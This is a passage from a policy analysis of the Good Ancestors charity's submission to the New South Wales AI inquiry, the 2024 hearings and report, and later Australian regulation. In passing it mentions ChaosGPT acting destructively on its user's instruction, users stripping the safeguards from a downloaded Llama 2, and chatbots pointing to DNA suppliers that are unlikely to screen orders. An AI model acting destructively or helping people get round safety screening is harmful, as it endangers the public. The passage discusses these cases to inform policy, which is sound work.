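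The drawback of that choice is that every project built on the same powerful model would get at least the same high rating, so reviewers could face a long queue of ordinary office tools. It would make sense for a single expert body to rate each model once, and for agencies to rate only their own uses.

A rating also changes little unless it has consequences. Bello y Villarino and Weatherall (2023), researchers at the publicly funded ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), raised this problem with the existing framework in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales*. They wrote that whoever is best placed to assess a system may have a reason to understate its risk, and argued that risk assessment works only if organisations face consequences for doing it badly or ignoring the result. A second axis without the charity's liability terms would have the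 same weakness.

The charity and its critics also agreed most on purchasing. At the March hearing Bello y Villarino recommended putting safety requirements in government contracts, which he considered manageable for a state. He cited Canada's federal government, which had required impact assessments of automated systems for about three years. Bennett Moses and colleagues thought purchasing guidelines would achieve much more than ethical principles that nobody enforced.

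### The chess analogy and human review

The framework also relied on people to check AI-supported decisions and take responsibility for them. Good Ancestors agreed with this for the time being, but used its chess analogy to argue that this arrangement would not last.

A player who weighs up a weak program's suggestions can explain the final choice and take responsibility for it. Once overruling the program makes the results worse, it is sensible to accept its moves, but the player can't explain why they are good and so can't explain accepting them. A person is still formally responsible but no longer checks anything. The pressure to use AI for urgent work and around the clock makes the problem worse.

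The analogy is persuasive about expert judgements that a person can't easily verify, but less so about the charity's own chatbot example. Anyone reading that conversation could see that the chatbot should not encourage suicide. The difficulty is the number of conversations and the speed of the replies. Chess also has an undisputed winner, so we can tell that the program is better than the player. Public services often have to balance aims such as speed and fairness, and a human reviewer may be needed to decide between them even when the AI is better at the technical work.

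### Whether the law should single out AI

Good Ancestors assumed that AI was a sensible thing to regulate, an assumption that several of the inquiry's legal experts did not share. Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, told the committee that AI was too poorly defined and too unstable a category to regulate. She gave the example of digital tapes, which could make perfect copies of music. Australia set up a special copyright scheme for them, but the scheme did not cover CDs and other technologies that came later.

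She and her colleagues also argued that the harms people associate with AI often have other causes. Robodebt, the federal scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients, used automation but not AI. A simple scripted program could tell users to harm themselves whenever they typed certain words. An AI law would miss both, so they preferred to update the laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and government decisions. (One of the two research groups behind their submission disclosed that it received funding from Google.)

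ADM+S took a similar view. Bello y Villarino and Kimberlee Weatherall wrote that regulation usually works better when it targets activities, behaviour, decisions or outcomes. At the hearing, Weatherall said that rewriting laws for each new technology was "a loser's game". This is a direct objection to the second axis, which rates the technology separately from its use.

The scripted chatbot is a good objection to a law that covers only AI, but it doesn't refute the second axis. An assessor can read a script and find the dangerous line before the service opens, which nobody can do with a large language model. The second axis is based on that difference, and an agency could apply it to any complex software without first deciding whether it counted as AI.

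Outcome-based laws also work poorly for catastrophes. Releasing a deadly virus is already a crime, but prosecuting someone afterwards would not undo the harm. Societies therefore restrict some dangerous things before anyone misuses them. Bennett Moses accepted such restrictions where a problem comes from a particular technology, and gave human cloning as an example. ADM+S also left room for debate about banning certain new capabilities. The disagreement is therefore about whether catastrophic risk comes from a group of models that a law can identify.

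Good Ancestors didn't identify that group clearly. It used "frontier models" to mean state-of-the-art ones, which keeps the term current but leaves a company unsure whether the law covers its product. The Campaign for AI Safety, by contrast, proposed that government agencies not use models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly the amount for GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. This rule is clear, but it would stop agencies from using any of the leading models of 2026, even for harmless work. The Campaign expected to revise the threshold as safety research progressed.

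In 2024 Good Ancestors told the Treasury that technology-neutral law might not protect consumers in practice, because generative AI has unusual behaviour, capabilities and supply chains.

### Expertise, research and imported DNA

Some of the requests needed only money and staff. Good Ancestors asked the state's law enforcement agencies to forecast new threats and to tell state and federal regulators when a risk was too large for the police to handle. It also wanted specialists in biosecurity and counter-terrorism to work temporarily in the offices that dealt with AI. These measures were inexpensive and would have been useful even if the charity had overestimated the danger.

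The submission also asked the state to fund AI safety research at Australian universities. The charity compared the state of the field to inventing the supercar before the airbag. The research topics included interpretability, ways of supervising very capable systems, tests of what models can do, and alignment, which means making an AI's aims match human values.

The submission's largest request of this kind was for a national laboratory, shared with other governments, to test AI models and keep monitoring them in use. The submission cited new bodies in Singapore, the European Union and the United Kingdom. New South Wales could have paid for its own laboratory, but testing a frontier model thoroughly requires the developer's cooperation, which a national body would be more likely to get.

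The most precise proposal concerned synthetic DNA, which laboratories can order from companies that make it to specification. The federal agriculture department already required permits to import synthetic DNA, and Good Ancestors wanted it to add a condition that the foreign supplier screen orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. This addressed a weakness seen in the MIT classroom exercise, where chatbots had named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. Screening would also restrict access to the materials an attacker needs, so it would help however the attacker had acquired the knowledge. However, New South Wales could only ask for the change, and an import rule would not cover DNA made in Australia.

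### The state as wicketkeeper

Good Ancestors thought New South Wales might have to act first because the Commonwealth was ignoring risks that were a few years away. The federal discussion paper had not mentioned catastrophic risks. The charity feared a "gold rush" approach, in which the government pursued economic growth and worried only about harms that had already begun.

Good Ancestors objected to two comparisons it had heard at a public meeting. One was the federal adviser's remark about the Wright brothers and a Mars colony. Good Ancestors took this as a claim about timing, and said it contradicted the state's own view that AI was advancing rapidly. The adviser may also have meant that nobody can write good rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. The charity would presumably answer that its requests for forecasting and testing don't depend on knowing the technology's details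 in advance.

The other came from a senior public servant, who compared AI to a kitchen knife, an everyday item that is occasionally dangerous but probably needs no special regulation. The charity replied that undress apps had no useful purpose, that knives were not about to become dramatically more capable, and that nobody was running experiments that suggested knives might soon act by themselves. The last two points are strong, but the first applies only to some AI products, so the public servant could have accepted it and still defended light regulation for the rest.

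The charity proposed that New South Wales argue its case in National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders. If the other governments were slow, the state could act as a "wicketkeeper", the cricket player who stands behind the batter and stops the balls that get past.

The state's powers limit what it could prevent. Bello y Villarino and Weatherall listed 26 examples of legal problems that AI raises. They assigned six to the Commonwealth alone, 19 to both levels of government, and only one, the use of data in allocating rental housing, to New South Wales alone. In their example of an AI system for assessing mortgages, the model's developer, the company that adapts the model and the bank might all be outside New South Wales. The only link to the state might be the branch employee who uses the system, and rules aimed at that employee alone could achieve very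 little.

The Campaign for AI Safety shared the charity's fears but was more realistic about what a state could do. It told the committee that the Commonwealth was responsible for most of the relevant law and that federal regulation would probably work best. It acknowledged that no leading developer did large training runs in New South Wales. It still proposed a state ban on developing models more powerful than GPT-4, but expected the ban to have minimal effect.

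The Campaign still saw a way for the state to influence developers. Google, Meta and Microsoft all had offices and customers in New South Wales, so the state could set conditions on what they supplied there, such as requiring them to disclose safety test results. If other countries began to license AI developers, New South Wales could accept high-risk systems only from companies they had licensed. The state would then not have to judge the models itself, which Good Ancestors' interpretability test would require. But in 2023, foreign governments were still only considering licensing schemes.

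## The hearings, the report and what governments did next

The committee held public hearings at Parliament House in Sydney on 8 and 11 March 2024. Neither Good Ancestors nor the Campaign for AI Safety was on the witness list.

### CSIRO's evidence

The first witnesses came from CSIRO, the science agency that Good Ancestors had accused of playing down the danger from AI. Stefan Hajkowicz worked on technology strategy and foresight, and told the committee he had written Australia's national AI road map and ethics framework. Paul Tyler led a data privacy team.

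Near the end of their session, Abigail Boyd of the Greens asked Hajkowicz for his "p(doom)", a half-joking term among AI researchers for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity. According to NSW Parliament's transcript, he answered that AI was "very low on the list" of things that might do so. He said people already had the means to destroy themselves and were still "way more risky than AI". He thought much of the media coverage about the end of humanity had no basis in anything we can see. He accepted that AI carried significant risks and big unknowns, but said that failing to use it was also a risk because the economy might not grow. When Boyd pressed him for a number, he said "somewhere at the lower end of the scale".

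His comparison between humans and AI doesn't address the charity's argument about terrorism, which concerned humans who use AI. If a chatbot helped someone start a pandemic, that danger might appear under "people" on a list that separates people from AI. His point about evidence was stronger, because the charity's only example of a rogue AI was ChaosGPT, whose user had instructed it to be destructive. But a place on a list doesn't show how likely a danger is, and he didn't say what period he had in mind.

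Hajkowicz was less dismissive about terrorism. Stephen Lawrence had asked him earlier whether AI created national security risks from violent extremism, and he said the risk had gone up. He was referring to impersonation and mass deception, possibly by a foreign power, rather than pathogens. He added that Australia could defend itself with the same tools, and that cybersecurity was not one of his strong areas of expertise.

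Some of Hajkowicz's other answers supported the charity's case for rating the AI systems themselves. CSIRO had counted about 125 foundation models, which are general models that other people adapt for their own purposes. He said the inventors "did not even envisage" many of those purposes. He also thought a version of ChatGPT without guardrails was one of the main risks for 2024 and 2025. By then Meta had published Llama 2, a model that users could download and strip of its safeguards.

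Cameron Murphy, a Labor member, asked how people could make an AI forget their personal information. Tyler replied that a large model may appear to have forgotten something until a user finds a trick that brings it back, and that nobody had a technical solution. He was talking about privacy, but a developer trying to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a trained model would face the same difficulty.

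### Liability and the role of the state

Murphy also asked whether industrial manslaughter laws might one day extend to AI programmers. Hajkowicz didn't know exactly, but said people remained accountable under existing law when they used AI. He gave the example of Air Canada, which had tried to blame its chatbot for giving customers wrong information about fares and had lost. The case shows that a business may have to pay for mistakes made by AI it deploys, a cost Good Ancestors wanted developers to share.

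Lawrence suggested that a developer might be responsible for harm it could have foreseen at release, or for harm it discovered later and went on profiting from. He drew on the prosecution of Backpage, an American classified advertising site whose owners learned that people were using it for crimes and kept running it. The charity's proposed election offence had no such test of fault. Hajkowicz agreed that anyone who knows their system is causing harm should stop and fix it, though he said developers sometimes argue this is impossible.

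Hajkowicz was open to the charity's idea about watermarks. Labelling AI-generated images was voluntary, and he thought a compulsory rule might be worth considering, especially for material about elections, because anyone who left off the label would then clearly have done something wrong. But he also said existing tools could not detect much AI-generated material, so investigators would struggle to find people who broke the rule.

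Jacqui Munro, a Liberal member, asked whether states should regulate AI at all or just respond to the Commonwealth. Hajkowicz was worried about coordination, because companies he worked with were already asking whether the New South Wales framework applied to them and whether Victoria would write another one. He thought Australia had focused plenty on ethics and risk but too little on putting AI to use, and he wanted governments to consider paying for new models in areas such as health care and weather forecasting. Good Ancestors had warned the committee about this enthusiasm for growth. In response to that concern, Hajkowicz said regulation had to keep AI safe without stopping innovation, but he didn't say how to balance the two.

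### Schools as a test of state control

The hearing on 11 March began with education, which states control directly. Amber Flohm of the NSW Teachers Federation, the union for public school teachers, reminded members of their own statement that "failure to plan and to regulate is simply not an option". According to NSW Parliament's transcript, she said AI companies had been able to approach school principals directly and sell them products. Murphy concluded that almost anything could get into a school.

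Flohm wanted the education department to check products centrally, and to require companies to meet privacy and equity standards before they could offer anything to the government. Good Ancestors' purchasing proposal would also make suppliers satisfy the state before a sale. Flohm's checks are easier to carry out than a test of interpretability, because officials can find out where a product sends students' data.

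She also gave the committee a reason to doubt that written rules were enough. Education ministers had agreed on a national framework for AI in schools in late 2023, but research involving a few thousand teachers suggested that teachers didn't know about it. The University of Sydney had taken a more practical approach to students' use of AI. It accepted that a ban would not work for most assignments and planned to keep some supervised exams to confirm what students knew.

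### The report of July 2024

The committee tabled its report, with 12 recommendations, on 25 July 2024. In a media release (NSW Legislative Council, *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence in New South Wales*, 2024), it presented them as balancing the opportunities, risks and challenges of AI.

The committee's report discusses Good Ancestors mainly in paragraphs 3.17 to 3.19. The committee summarised the charity's warnings about rogue AI, pathogens, elections and terrorism, then presented Hajkowicz's reply. This made the disagreement look wider than it was, because Boyd had asked Hajkowicz only about the end of humanity, and Hajkowicz had told Lawrence that AI increased the risk of terrorism.

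The report includes the charity's warnings in the evidence the committee received. In its own comments, in paragraphs 3.89 to 3.95, the committee named automated decisions, privacy, facial recognition and disinformation, but did not mention catastrophic risk. It gave no reason for the omission. Members may have agreed with Hajkowicz, or they may have thought the subject was beyond a state's powers.

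By contrast, the committee repeatedly cited the Campaign for AI Safety, which shared the charity's fears, but mostly on harms that AI was already causing. This fits the idea that the committee found present harms easier to use, though two submissions are too few to prove a pattern.

Several of the recommendations dealt with subjects that Good Ancestors had raised, though usually in a milder form.

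| Subject | Good Ancestors' request | The committee's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Public awareness | Controls on AI products, because education alone would not stop deepfakes | Community education campaigns |
| Other governments | National action, with the state ready to go first if others were slow | A consistent approach between governments |
| New laws | Criminal offences, conditions on developers and liability for harm | A review of gaps in existing law |
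| Testing | A national laboratory to test and monitor AI models | A mention of model testing and a federal AI safety institute |

The greatest difference is timing. Recommendation 7 was for consistency between governments, which helps companies that work in several states. But a state that waits for agreement cannot also act as the wicketkeeper Good Ancestors described.

The committee wanted the review of existing law done "as a matter of priority", partly to avoid duplicating laws, according to iTnews' *NSW gov asked to employ multiple 'chief AI officers'*. This was close to the approach of the legal experts who preferred to update existing laws, but the review could still have helped Good Ancestors. The charity had complained that it wasn't clear whether ChaosGPT had broken any Australian law, and such a review can answer that kind of question.

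The main proposal in the iTnews story was for chief AI officers. The committee also asked the government to investigate creating an Office of AI and to consider a public register of the automated decision-making systems that agencies used. A register would help residents find out that a computer had been involved in a decision, but it would not show agencies whether the underlying model was dangerous.

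Recommendation 12 most closely matches the charity's requests, because it mentions model testing and a federal AI safety institute. Australia had no such institute in July 2024. Britain and the United States had announced theirs in November 2023, and Australia and other governments had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to cooperate on AI safety science. The idea was widely known, so the overlap is not evidence that the committee took it from Good Ancestors.

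### The state government's response

The New South Wales government responded in October 2024. It supported four recommendations and supported four more in principle, which normally means agreeing with the aim without promising the particular measure. It noted two, which commits it to nothing, and refused one. The remaining recommendation was addressed to the Legislative Council, so the government did not have to decide on it.

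The response relied heavily on the Commonwealth, which was reasonable at the time because the federal government had published a plan for mandatory rules only a month earlier. But this reliance meant New South Wales would have little of its own to replace the federal plan if it failed.

Most of the state's next steps concerned its own agencies. It renamed the AI Assurance Framework the AI Assessment Framework but kept it as a self-assessment. In 2025 it set up an Office for AI within Digital NSW to help agencies use AI responsibly. The office could in principle become the single expert body that the second axis would need, but it had no authority over developers.

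### Sexual deepfakes

In 2024 the Commonwealth made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, punishable by up to six years in prison. New South Wales already had offences covering altered intimate images. In 2025 the state also made it a crime to create a sexually explicit deepfake of a real, identifiable person without consent, even if nobody shares it, punishable by up to three years in prison.

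These laws deal with the harm that Good Ancestors described, but unlike its proposed list of toxic products, they punish what a person does, whichever program that person uses. They therefore also cover someone who uses a general image generator. Their weakness is that they apply only after somebody has created the image, and the victim may never find out who did it.

In September 2025 the Commonwealth announced that it would make technology companies responsible for preventing access to "nudify" services, another name for undress apps. Two months later the eSafety Commissioner, the federal online safety regulator, reported that a British company behind some widely used services had blocked Australian users after a formal warning. Other providers can take its place, but the case shows that a national regulator can sometimes influence a business overseas.

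### The federal guardrails

The federal plan of September 2024 proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. It defined high risk in two ways. One definition depended on how an organisation used the AI, much like the New South Wales framework. The other covered advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody could foresee all their uses and risks. That reasoning was very similar to Good Ancestors' case for its second axis, though many other groups made the same argument. The European Union had adopted special rules for such models earlier that year.

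Meanwhile, Sadler took many of the charity's requests to a federal inquiry, the Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence. This time Good Ancestors appeared at a hearing. The committee's chair, Tony Sheldon of Labor, and deputy chair, David Shoebridge of the Greens, were both senators for New South Wales, according to the membership list in the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024).

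The Senate committee reported in November 2024 and went much further than its state counterpart. *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds* (Dickinson, 2024) reported that the committee called for a dedicated law on high-risk AI across the whole economy. The law would include a non-exhaustive list of high-risk uses, which had to cover general-purpose models such as large language models, so a developer could not avoid the law by arguing that its model had no particular purpose. Unlike the state committee, the Senate committee was advising a government that could pass such a law for the whole country.

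Before the federal election of May 2025, Australians for AI Safety, the group for which Sadler was a spokesperson, published another open letter. In it, the group asked for an AI safety institute and an Australian AI Act with mandatory guardrails. The Labor government won the election and moved away from the guardrails over the following months. In August the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until reviews had found the gaps in existing law. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and regulators instead of mandatory guardrails.

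The Australian Government (2026) formally replied to the Senate committee in March 2026, sixteen months after the final report. Its overview set out three aims: "Capture the opportunity", "Spread the benefits" and "Keep Australians safe". The decision to drop the guardrails was close to what Good Ancestors had feared in 2023. The government argued that existing laws already covered much of the harm and that regulators could deal with gaps as they appeared. That approach works better for privacy or consumer complaints than for a catastrophe.

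### The AI Safety Institute

In November 2025 the Commonwealth announced an Australian AI Safety Institute, with $29.9 million in funding and a planned start in early 2026. Its tasks were to test and monitor advanced AI, share what it learned with other countries' institutes, and advise ministers and regulators on where the law might need to change. It was similar to the national laboratory that Good Ancestors had described to the New South Wales committee two years earlier, and to the institute that Sadler's coalition had requested before the election. The government presented it as meeting the commitment it had made in Seoul, so the campaign did not originate the promise, though it may have helped keep up the pressure to meet it.

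The institute has no power to license a model or keep one off the market. If its testers find that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they can warn the developer and the government, but a minister or regulator could act only if a law allowed it.
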